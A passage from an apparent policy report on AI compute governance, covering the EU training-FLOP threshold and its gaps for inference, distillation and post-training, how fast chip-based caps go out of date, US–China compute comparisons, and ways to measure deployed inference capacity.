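Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With an error of 30 percent, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Unlike TPP, the FLOP total counts every operation equally, regardless of its numerical precision.

As a general rule, developers should include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines make several exceptions.

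| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the developer then distils | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
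| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

Answering users' requests after release doesn't count either, since the total covers only work done to improve the model before deployment.

### More computation per answer

A model can do more if its operator lets it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, use a simple formula for repeated tries. If each one succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of t tries succeeds is:

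1 − (1 − r)^t

A model that succeeds on 1 percent of tries has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 99 percent chance in 500. More tries don't help a model whose success rate is zero.

The operator also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 20 percent of the time. In 21 attempts, it will almost certainly give the right answer at least once, but a majority vote will be right only about one time in a thousand. Extra attempts are therefore most useful for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

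Ord cites a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference to match one trained with 10^27. Under the rule of thumb, it would match a model trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, if the gains continue that far. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, so developers can already run models across a range that wide.

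DeepSeek-R1 had leading performance for its time, even though its training compute was below the EU threshold. According to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, and it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

### Capability from other models and from cheap training

A distilled model gets much of its ability from a larger model, but the EU total leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That model then generates a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including this text, takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's official total is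 the sum of the last two figures, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the threshold even though training the larger model took six times the threshold.

Epoch AI points to DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Results from such a small language model may not hold for current ones, but large developers also use distillation. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

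Post-training counts towards the total, but a small amount can improve a model's capability a lot. Reasoning training raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 10 percent to 71 percent. Epoch AI estimates that this training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model. Under the EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An outside company could therefore have done the same training on an open model without taking on a provider's duties.

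This route is less useful to the largest developers, because their post-training now uses a lot of compute. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to post-train Grok 4, ten times the EU threshold before counting any pre-training. Developers are most likely to stay under the threshold if they add a modest amount of reasoning training to a mid-sized model, as DeepSeek did.

Tools add capability without any training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which lets a Claude model edit files and run programs. Two companies can offer the same model with very different tools, and the training FLOP will be identical.

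### Ord's argument about copies

The training total is also the same whether a developer runs one copy of a model or a million. When a large training run ends, the developer can use the vast number of chips it required to run the finished model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that those chips could run "millions" of copies. Ord considers this number important for governance because it determines how much a new model can affect the world on the day it is ready.

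Now suppose the developer reaches the same capability by using 100 times more inference per task instead of more pre-training. Chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000, and they complete 1 percent as many tasks. The developer could run more copies at a slower speed, but the total output would be the same.

Ord concludes that the initial impact of such a model would be weaker. The first AI systems able to do a person's job might cost more to run than that person's wages. Governments could see demonstrations and researchers could study the systems before they were cheap enough to transform the economy. Stealing the model would also be less attractive, because the thief would still have to pay for inference.

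The 1 percent figure probably overstates the loss. Ord compares the reasoning model with an equally capable one that got its ability from pre-training, but that model would be larger and need more computation per token. By the rule of thumb, 100 times more inference improves capability about as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute. If developers divide extra training compute evenly between parameters and data, the larger model has about 3 to 10 times as many parameters. The same chips would then complete 3 to 10 percent as many tasks with the reasoning model as with the larger one.

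The chip time needed for extra inference also depends on how the operator uses it. A hundred separate attempts at a question can share one reading of it, so they take slightly less than 100 times the chip time of one attempt. A single answer 100 times as long can take more than 100 times the chip time, because the KV cache grows as the answer gets longer. For Kimi K2.6 with an 8,000-token input, lengthening the reply from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 makes the final cache 12 times as large, so far fewer replies fit in memory at once.

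### How long the delay lasts

Falling costs gradually restore the lost copies. The table shows how long it would take to make up a hundredfold loss at the rates given in earlier sections.

| Assumption | Gain per year | Time to make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock of chips, central estimate for an established capability | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Same efficiency gain, and chip capacity growing 4.6-fold a year | 14 times | 1.8 years |
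| Fixed stock of chips, fastest price fall for a new capability | 52 times | 1.2 years |

The last row takes the 75-fold yearly fall in price that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. This still counts any fall in profit margins as a gain in efficiency, so 1.2 years is probably too short. The delay in the second row may also be slightly too short, since the threefold estimate could include some gains from better chips. A delay of 1.5 to 4 years seems reasonable for a hundredfold increase in inference, and a shorter one if the true loss is only a factor of 10 or 30.

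Some of the delay may pass before a model appears. Ord suggested in October 2025 that leading companies might already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that served GPT-4, counting extra chips and better algorithms. Such a company could offer a model that uses 100 times GPT-4's inference per task about as widely as GPT-4 was offered at launch.

The argument is not very reassuring about uses that need only a few copies. Ord notes that someone seeking information on chemical or biological weapons might want high performance on a small number of tasks, and could use a lot of inference on each. For that person, having 10,000 copies available instead of a million makes no difference. More inference also lets weaker models reach the necessary performance, so it matters more that the threshold omits test-time compute.

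### Adding inference to the threshold

Ord suggests fixing the threshold by giving it two tiers. It would cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, that its developer has trained to benefit from long reasoning. The second tier would probably have covered DeepSeek-R1. In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warns against also counting deployment compute toward the threshold, because whether a model was covered would then depend partly on how someone uses it.

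Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose such a measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute:

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights. "OOM" means orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues do not set values for the weights, but Ord's example implies that a factor of ten in inference is worth three-quarters as much as a factor of ten in training, so the following example uses a = 1 and b = 0.75. Its figures are invented, and its logarithms are base 10.

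| Model | Training FLOP | Inference FLOP per task | Score with b = 0.75 | Score with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, short answers | 10^26 | 10^14 | 36.5 | 33.0 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 10^24 | 10^17 | 36.75 | 32.5 |

The small model scores slightly higher than the large one when b is 0.75, despite having a hundredth of the training compute, but lower when b is 0.5. Both weights are within the range of the rule of thumb, and the right one varies with the task, so a company near a legal limit would have good reason to dispute whichever weight was chosen.

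The score also depends on whether C_inf covers one task, as in the example, or all use of the model. If a regulator used the total for all users, the score would rise with a model's popularity even if its abilities stayed the same. The formula has no plateau, so a weak model's score keeps rising with extra inference long after its performance has stopped improving. It also leaves out the computation used to train a distilled model's teacher. The formula illustrates how training and inference can substitute for each other, but it is too imprecise for a legal threshold.

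### Declared budgets and tests at several budgets

Caparelli Piochi proposes keeping inference separate from the training total. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call, and auditors would check this against signed technical specifications and logs. Testers would then look for dangerous capabilities at that maximum, because a test at a lower budget can miss capabilities the deployed model has.

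Testing at several budgets also shows whether the largest budget is high enough. Suppose a model solves 5 percent of a set of hacking problems with 10,000 tokens per problem, 20 percent with 100,000 and 35 percent with a million. Its score is still climbing, so someone with a larger budget will probably solve more. Scores of 5, 20 and 21 percent would be better evidence that extra tokens alone add little.

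These tests can be expensive. Artificial Analysis recorded a cost of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, a 500-task test costs about $13,000, and repeating it with 100 times the budget would cost about $1.3 million. Testers could save money by using the largest budgets only on problems that the model fails with smaller budgets.

A per-call limit is easy to get around with agents. Caparelli Piochi notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls, each with long reasoning. If a developer declares a maximum of 100,000 tokens per call and an agent makes 500 calls, the task can use up to 50 million tokens. Regulators would do better to ask for the budget per task, including all calls and tools. But the developer of an open model can't control how much compute others use to run it, so Caparelli Piochi proposes a disclosure in the model's documentation instead. Caparelli Piochi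 also acknowledges that declared budgets don't address distillation.

The EU could adopt much of this without changing the Act. According to Ord, its code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute when assessing the most advanced models. California would have more difficulty because, Ord believes, SB 53 doesn't allow a switch from compute to capability thresholds.

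Epoch AI and co-writers from Google DeepMind recommend research into how each use of compute contributes to capability, along with expert testing and automated benchmarks. They also suggest regulating particular applications or whole organisations. A company-wide rule would help with distillation when one company trains both the large and small models, because officials would not have to decide which model each operation counts towards.

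### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of the threshold can accept most of these criticisms, since they don't expect it to measure capability precisely. Heim and Koessler want to use it to pick out models for closer examination, and Epoch AI agrees that it could do this. Ord adds that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most training compute.

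This answers the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models well. The EU's legal standard moves with the most advanced models, so the developer of an older or weaker model can argue that it is no longer one of them. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and comply with the extra duties until the Commission decides.

The Commission can designate a model that the 10^25 FLOP threshold misses, such as DeepSeek-R1, but someone first has to notice the model and test it with enough inference compute. If officials look closely only at models above the threshold, they have no routine way to find capable models below it. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a developer can follow the counting rules and still report a low total for a very capable model.

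The filter also relies on what developers report. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that a developer could claim that it spread its compute over several models, or that much of the compute contributed nothing to the final model. Ansari found that regulators have no independent technical way to check such claims.

Models that a company keeps to itself are harder to regulate with a training-compute threshold. Ord argues that the EU threshold requires oversight only once a developer puts a model on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include some internal uses, such as those essential to providing a product to customers. A model used only for the company's own research could still fall outside that interpretation.

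The threshold doesn't account for how many copies of a model are running. This isn't a problem when it is used to filter for dangerous abilities, but it means the threshold can't be used to estimate how much AI work a company can do. Officials can partly account for scale when designating models, because designation can be based on a model's impact as well as its capabilities.

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to examine but would let more capable models through. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, of which 81 will exceed 10^26. Moving the EU threshold to 10^26 would therefore cut the regulator's list by about half. A developer could then use 28 times as much training compute as DeepSeek used for R1, add long reasoning, and stay below the limit.

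## How fast a fixed limit goes out of date, and when chip counts still hold

Officials and analysts use chip counts to set absolute limits and to make relative comparisons. The November limit of 12 million TPP is absolute because it uses a fixed amount of computing power to represent a fixed amount of AI work. Rising efficiency can make such a limit obsolete within a few years. It affects a comparison, such as an estimate that the United States has six times as much computing power as China, only if one side gains more than the other.

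### How quickly a cap loosens

Suppose the work that each unit of counted hardware can do grows g-fold a year. After t years, an unchanged cap allows g^t times as much work:

work allowed after t years = work allowed today × g^t

To hold the amount of work steady, officials would have to divide the limit by g^t, which halves it every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g months. The table applies three growth rates from earlier sections to the 12 million TPP limit.

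| Source of the growth | g | Halving time | Work allowed after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold work steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better mix of chips | 1.8 | 14 months | 3.2 times | 3.7 million TPP |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 8 months | 9 times | 1.3 million TPP |
| Falling prices | 13 | 3 months | 169 times | 71,000 TPP |

An operator gets the 1.8-fold gain only by replacing old chips with ones that have more memory or faster links for the same TPP. The threefold gain comes from better models, so it also applies to old chips. An operator who replaced both might gain 5.4-fold a year, a halving time of about five months, though the two rates may overlap.

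The threefold rate is a rough central figure. On science questions, its 90 percent interval ran from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which means halving times between 4 and 20 months. Even at the 1.5-fold rate, an unchanged cap allows more than twice as much work after two years.

The 13-fold rate is too high for a fixed stock of chips because it includes falling hardware prices, which add nothing to chips an operator already owns. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) split the price of a token into the cost of each arithmetic operation, the operations needed per parameter, and the number of parameters needed to match a model of a given quality. They assume that the cost per operation falls by a factor of 1.4 a year. Removing that factor lowers the 13-fold rate to about 9.

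Thinner profit margins explain some of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues used the slowest of several published price trends, a ninefold yearly fall, partly to limit this effect. A regulator who took the 13-fold rate at face value would conclude that the cap should fall to the equivalent of four or five H100s within two years.

A cap that restricts old tasks less over time can also restrict the newest tasks more, because the best available results take more computation each year. In two years, the same cap would limit the use of today's models much less but could still keep the site from running the best new ones on a large scale.

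### Efficiency that cancels out

For two operators, A and B, the comparison works like this:

capacity of A ÷ capacity of B = (chips of A ÷ chips of B) × (output per chip of A ÷ output per chip of B)

If new software triples output per chip for both operators, the ratio of their outputs per chip stays the same, and so does the result. A ranking by chip count is wrong only when the operator with fewer chips gets enough extra output from each one to make up the difference.

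If B gets every improvement d years before A, and improvements raise output per chip g-fold a year, B's advantage per chip is g^d. With g = 3, a four-month head start gives B 1.4 times A's output per chip, and a one-year head start gives it 3 times. B would need to stay about 20 months ahead to make up for having a sixth as many chips.

Private efficiency gains often go to the actor that already has more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that the biggest spenders can hire large research teams and increasingly keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and training data in 2019 but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips. In such cases, chip counts rank the actors correctly but understate the gap between them.

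Even published methods can help one side more than the other. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes training innovations that help at any scale from "compute-dependent" ones that help disproportionately at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with a 10- to 50-fold gain in training efficiency at large scale. Multi-query attention, a way of shrinking the KV cache, gave no gain in training. In inference, wide expert parallelism likewise benefits only operators with many requests and fast links between chips.

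Two operators may also devote different shares of their chips to inference. Heim, in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, cites reports that around 60 percent of compute went to research and development. At that rate, a laboratory with 200,000 chips has 80,000 left for customers. A rival with half as many chips that uses 20 percent for research also has 80,000. In an emergency, the first could still run more inference than the second by pausing its research.

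Differences in hardware can be larger than any of these. Two chip stocks with equal H100-equivalents differed elevenfold in the number of coding agents they could run, so comparisons are most reliable between operators with similar chips.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Efficiency gains help both small and large actors. Pilz and colleagues point out that each year more actors can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), while any given budget, large or small, buys better performance (the *performance effect*). Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which used them for training data. The evidence Pilz and colleagues give concerns training. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

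In the main example, three actors have different budgets, and each can use only the models it trains. A large developer is the first to build a model with some dangerous ability, followed by a smaller company and eventually an individual. By the time the smaller company catches up, the large developer has a model with a more dangerous ability. A fixed limit goes out of date because of the access effect, but the actor with the most compute can stay ahead because of the performance effect.

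The example assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, but the leaders' budgets have grown quickly. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, though, everyone else can skip the cost of training, and users then differ mainly in how many chips they have for inference.

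The lead can also disappear if there is nothing further to gain. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits. Software has done this with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute can't do noticeably better.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turn this into a general result. Let P(C) be performance with an amount of compute C, and let one actor's effective compute grow faster than another's, at yearly rates b > a > 1. They call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes:

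P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C) → 0 as t grows

Any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that stops at 100 percent, is meek. A measure without an upper limit is generally meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Closely related measures can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually serve that engineer as well as an expensive one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and more compute keeps extending that time, which has no upper limit.

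The same split appears at inference. Suppose two actors run the same model on a hard problem that it solves in 1 percent of attempts. Both can recognise a correct answer, but one has enough compute for 100 attempts and the other for 600. Their chances of success are 63 percent and 99.8 percent. If efficiency triples, they can make 300 and 1,800 attempts, and the gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to 5. After another tripling, it is about a hundredth of a point. But if both make the same number of attempts on each problem, the second actor can always work on six times as many problems.

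Fogelson and colleagues leave that last case, in which an actor uses extra inference to do more tasks, for future work. It is the simplest case under this report's formula for completed tasks, because output grows in proportion to capacity and the ratio between actors' outputs never reaches one.

They conclude that for meek measures, compute controls only delay a rival. If the danger is that someone can automate a phishing campaign at all, a smaller actor will eventually be able to do it. But an advantage in chips can last if the danger depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, or how fast the attacker adapts to active defenders.

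The length of the delay is uncertain. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer with a constant training budget to one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. Under their formula, the second developer's lead in text prediction peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks. With an older estimate of how training compute improves prediction, the lead peaks after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether the result holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on their own output, because such models may acquire skills that human text doesn't contain.

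### Signs that compute is still scarce

If efficiency had made hardware unimportant, companies with good models would have chips to spare. During 2026, several of them were rationing access.

Epoch AI compared growth in the supply of tokens with growth in demand. It estimated in May that the world's inference capacity, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3.4-fold a year. Google was processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, and an estimate for all providers was similar. If demand is growing that fast, it nearly triples each year relative to capacity.

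These figures are weaker evidence of a shortage than they look, because Google's chips had the capacity to process every token counted. The tenfold growth therefore measures use rather than unmet demand. It also implies that providers got about 2.9 times as many tokens from each unit of capacity, which they could have done with smaller models, better software, more cached input or fuller use of their chips. Epoch AI cautions that nobody outside these companies knows the size of the models behind the totals.

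Its other comparison estimates demand from programmers. About 30 million people write software for a living, and in a 2025 survey around 47 percent of developers used AI daily. If all those daily users consumed tokens as heavily as staff at Meta or the heaviest users at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 500 million per second with 128,000-token inputs, or perhaps three times that with good caching. Supply falls within the range of estimated demand, so the estimate is consistent with either a shortage or a surplus.

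Rationing is more direct evidence. In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at busy times, and it stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate plans. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex, its coding assistant, rose to four million a week.

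Pricing explains part of this. Heim points out that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so any flat monthly fee needs a usage limit. Companies could raise prices until demand fell, but Heim thinks they prefer to ration so that everyone gets some access. A usage limit therefore shows that compute is scarce at the current price.

The shortage has also varied over the year. Reece (2026) quotes Anthropic's August announcement that it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits for Claude Code by 25 percent. A temporary 50 percent increase was ending at the same time, so customers' limits still fell by 17 percent.

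### Good models and few chips in China

The argument that efficiency discredits chip controls became prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The company had limited access to advanced chips, yet R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, critics of the controls concluded that a country no longer needed huge numbers of cutting-edge chips to compete in AI, so withholding them would achieve little.

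Rhodium Group, a research firm, disagreed. It expected developers elsewhere to adopt DeepSeek's methods and use the savings to build bigger models, an example of the performance effect. It also noted that DeepSeek had admitted a shortage of chips was holding it back.

Events since then support part of each argument. The critics were right that a shortage of chips has not left Chinese developers' models far behind in capability. In *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026, Epoch AI reported Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards's finding that the best open models, many of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025. The true lag may be longer, because the index tends to overstate the capabilities of open models.

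Chip counts may still help predict whether a company can meet demand. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it beat leading American models on some benchmarks. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that within days, demand had nearly exhausted the company's chips and it stopped accepting new subscribers. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals. A count of Moonshot's chips might have predicted this problem, which a test of the model's abilities would have missed.

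In November, the United States restricted the supply of chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, cite an analyst's estimate that these centres provide about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans. Replacing the lost chips with domestic ones would be slow, because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already running at 98 percent of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

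The two uses of a chip count can lead to very different conclusions about the same loss. If Chinese firms lost the full 30 percent of their capacity and their efficiency tripled each year, they would regain their old output on today's tasks in about four months. American firms' efficiency would improve at the same rate, so a sixfold American lead in compute would become an 8.6-fold lead and stay there until Chinese firms found more chips.

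Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how the lead might develop under two policies. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Lead in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent chips through large US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
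| Strict enforcement against rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without strict enforcement, the second scenario's 2027 figure would be 6 instead of 12. If efficiency triples each year, Chinese firms' methods would have to be 27 months ahead to offset a twelvefold disadvantage in chips, and there is no sign of a head start that long.

Ratios like these depend on how accurately analysts count Chinese chips. Kok and colleagues report a projection of about one million H100-equivalents in overseas centres at the end of 2026. If that is 30 percent of the total, Chinese firms have about 3.3 million. The upper estimate for restricted chips that have reached China is 1.2 million H100s. An analyst who left all of those out would calculate a sixfold lead when the true lead was about 4.4-fold.

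Other errors make China's position look better than it is. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, July 2026) reported that some of China's older and weaker chips were underused because of incompatible software and poor matching of supply with demand, while advanced chips were in short supply. A national total also doesn't show who holds the chips. Kok and colleagues quote an analyst who expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups like Moonshot may have to rent from these rivals.

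According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and others make a different argument against the controls, which is that tighter rules would push China to build its own chip industry sooner and end its dependence on American hardware. They assume that chips matter. Rhodium's figures give their argument some support, since under strict enforcement the American lead in 2030 would be 17-fold if Chinese chip production grows slowly but only fivefold if it grows quickly.

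## Choosing and collecting a measure of deployed inference capacity

An official could count every Chinese chip and still not know how much work those chips do. To estimate this, the official can adjust the count for memory, test the chips on a chosen model, or ask operators how much they produced. Spending and electricity use are cruder measures, but outsiders can often find them out. These measures can give very different results for the same building.

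### One data centre measured eight ways

Suppose a data centre has 16 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H200 at 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power, and adds about 14 percent for other equipment. At that rate, the site can run about 11,000 H200s. The operator then replaces them with 100 racks of GB300s, or 7,200 chips. Each GB300 needs 1,944 watts before adding the same 14 percent for other equipment, so the site's power use stays about the same.

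| Measure | 11,000 H200s | 7,200 GB300s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 16 MW | 16 MW | 1.0 |
| Simple memory-adjusted index | 15,000 | 23,000 | 1.5 |
| Rental cost per day | $420,000 | $680,000 | 1.6 |
| Output tokens per second, long cached inputs | 1.8 million | 3.5 million | 1.9 |
| TPP | 174 million | 432 million | 2.5 |
| Output tokens per second, short new inputs | 14 million | 54 million | 3.8 |
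| Coding agents at once | 15,400 | 414,000 | 27 |
| Coding tasks completed per day | 370,000 | 9.9 million | 27 |

The token rates come from the earlier formulas for Kimi K2.6, with each user getting at least 10 tokens per second, and are optimistic for both chips. The agent counts use the AA-AgentPerf rates of 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300. The last row uses invented figures of half an hour per task and a 50% success rate for each agent. Rental costs use August 2025 prices for long-term contracts, which were $1.60 an hour for an H200 and $3.96 for a GB300.

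The index is also invented, and much simpler than Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. It divides a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and memory size by those of an H100, multiplies the three ratios and takes the cube root. In this example it does not follow inference better than TPP does, because it rises less than TPP. The new chips have 2.5 times the total TPP of the site's old chips but only 9 percent more total bandwidth. Much of the GB300's advantage with large models also comes from the fast links that join 72 chips, which the index does not count. Adding memory to a chip rating would account for a design like the H20, but not for the move from eight-chip servers to racks.

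The 27-fold gain in agents may be too high. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) discloses that Nvidia tuned the GB300 entry, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and thinks the H200's result may have more room to improve. Artificial Analysis also announced that it verifies accuracy, but its methodology page doesn't describe such a check.

The choice of model can change the ratio just as much. On SemiAnalysis' AgentX test, NVIDIA claims that GB300 racks deliver up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A server with eight H200s has only 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the operator has to split the model between servers. A regulator who chose K3 as the reference model would conclude that old chips are nearly useless, but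 they are still useful to someone content to run a smaller model.

### Who can observe each measure, and how it fails

| Measure | What it tracks | Who can observe it | What makes it drift | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-adjusted chip index | Potential output of the hardware | Anyone with an inventory and data sheets | Better software and models | Designing chips around the formula |
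| Tokens per second on a reference model | Potential output of hardware and software | A tester with the same equipment | Ageing of the reference model | Tuning the system for or against the test |
| Tokens served | Actual use | The operator | Smaller models, more caching, longer reasoning | Changing which tokens count |
| Simultaneous agents | Potential output at a set reply speed | A tester with the same equipment | Ageing of the model and the recorded sessions | Tuning the system for or against the test |
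| Benchmark tasks per day | Potential completed work | The operator and a tester | Saturation and contamination | Training for the test, or holding back on it |
| Inference spending | The budget for running models | The company, its suppliers and auditors | Changes in prices and margins | Moving costs between accounts |
| Power | The size of the site | Utilities and inspectors | More efficient chips | Misstating what the equipment does |

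Public benchmarks have safeguards against vendors inflating their scores, but an operator close to a legal limit wants a low score and could get one by running poor software during the test. A regulator can avoid this by using the best published result for that type of hardware instead of testing the operator's own system. The rating then shows what the site could do with skilled engineers, which is the right quantity for a cap but overstates the daily output of an operator with weaker ones.

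Tokens served and inference spending measure current use, so they leave out how much output an operator could add in a day by pausing its training.

Spending is hard to interpret because chip prices change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May 2026. A company that rented the same chips at the new price would appear to have grown by 30 percent. Spending is still useful for spotting changes too large for prices to plausibly explain. For example, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $433 million for the whole of 2023 but almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone.

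### Why token totals mislead

Token totals are the only measure of use that large companies and a national government publish regularly. Fortune (2026) reported that Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, has called tokens "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand". Tokens work as a billing unit because each price applies to a particular model and to either input or output, but a grand total doesn't show which models processed the tokens or how many were input and how many were output.

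In October 2025, Google (2025) announced that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, or about 500 million per second. By May 2026, the figure was 1.2 billion per second. Epoch AI thinks that count very likely includes input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, Google would be generating about 130 million output tokens per second. At the 25 to 1 ratio typical of programming, it would be generating 46 million.

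Google also publishes a narrower total for its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. In October 2026 the API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million per second, up 40 percent in three months (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). This is about half the company-wide total from May, but it doesn't show that Google's traffic fell, because it covers only the API.

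Neither total shows which models generated the tokens. Google's products include search summaries, many of which a small model may write. A model that uses 3 billion parameters per token needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as Kimi K2.6 to process each token, but its tokens count the same.

China's official figures cover a whole country, and they have grown much faster.

| Date | Tokens per day |
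|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 100 billion |
| Start of 2025 | over 1 trillion |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 trillion |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion |

The figures for early 2024 and June 2025 come from TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). The figures for the next three dates come from CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026), and the last figure comes from TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

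These numbers don't fit together well. If daily use had risen in a straight line between the reported dates, the total for 2025 would be about 15 quadrillion, not 21.1 quadrillion. Use rose 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and then about 3.6-fold in the second. Agents may explain some of that jump, since they reread the same context at every step, but officials may also have changed what they count. Also, 500 trillion a day is 5.8 billion per second, more than the 5 billion the research group Exponential View had estimated for the entire world a few months earlier. Unless world traffic grew extraordinarily fast in between, at least one of those two totals must differ in scope from its label.

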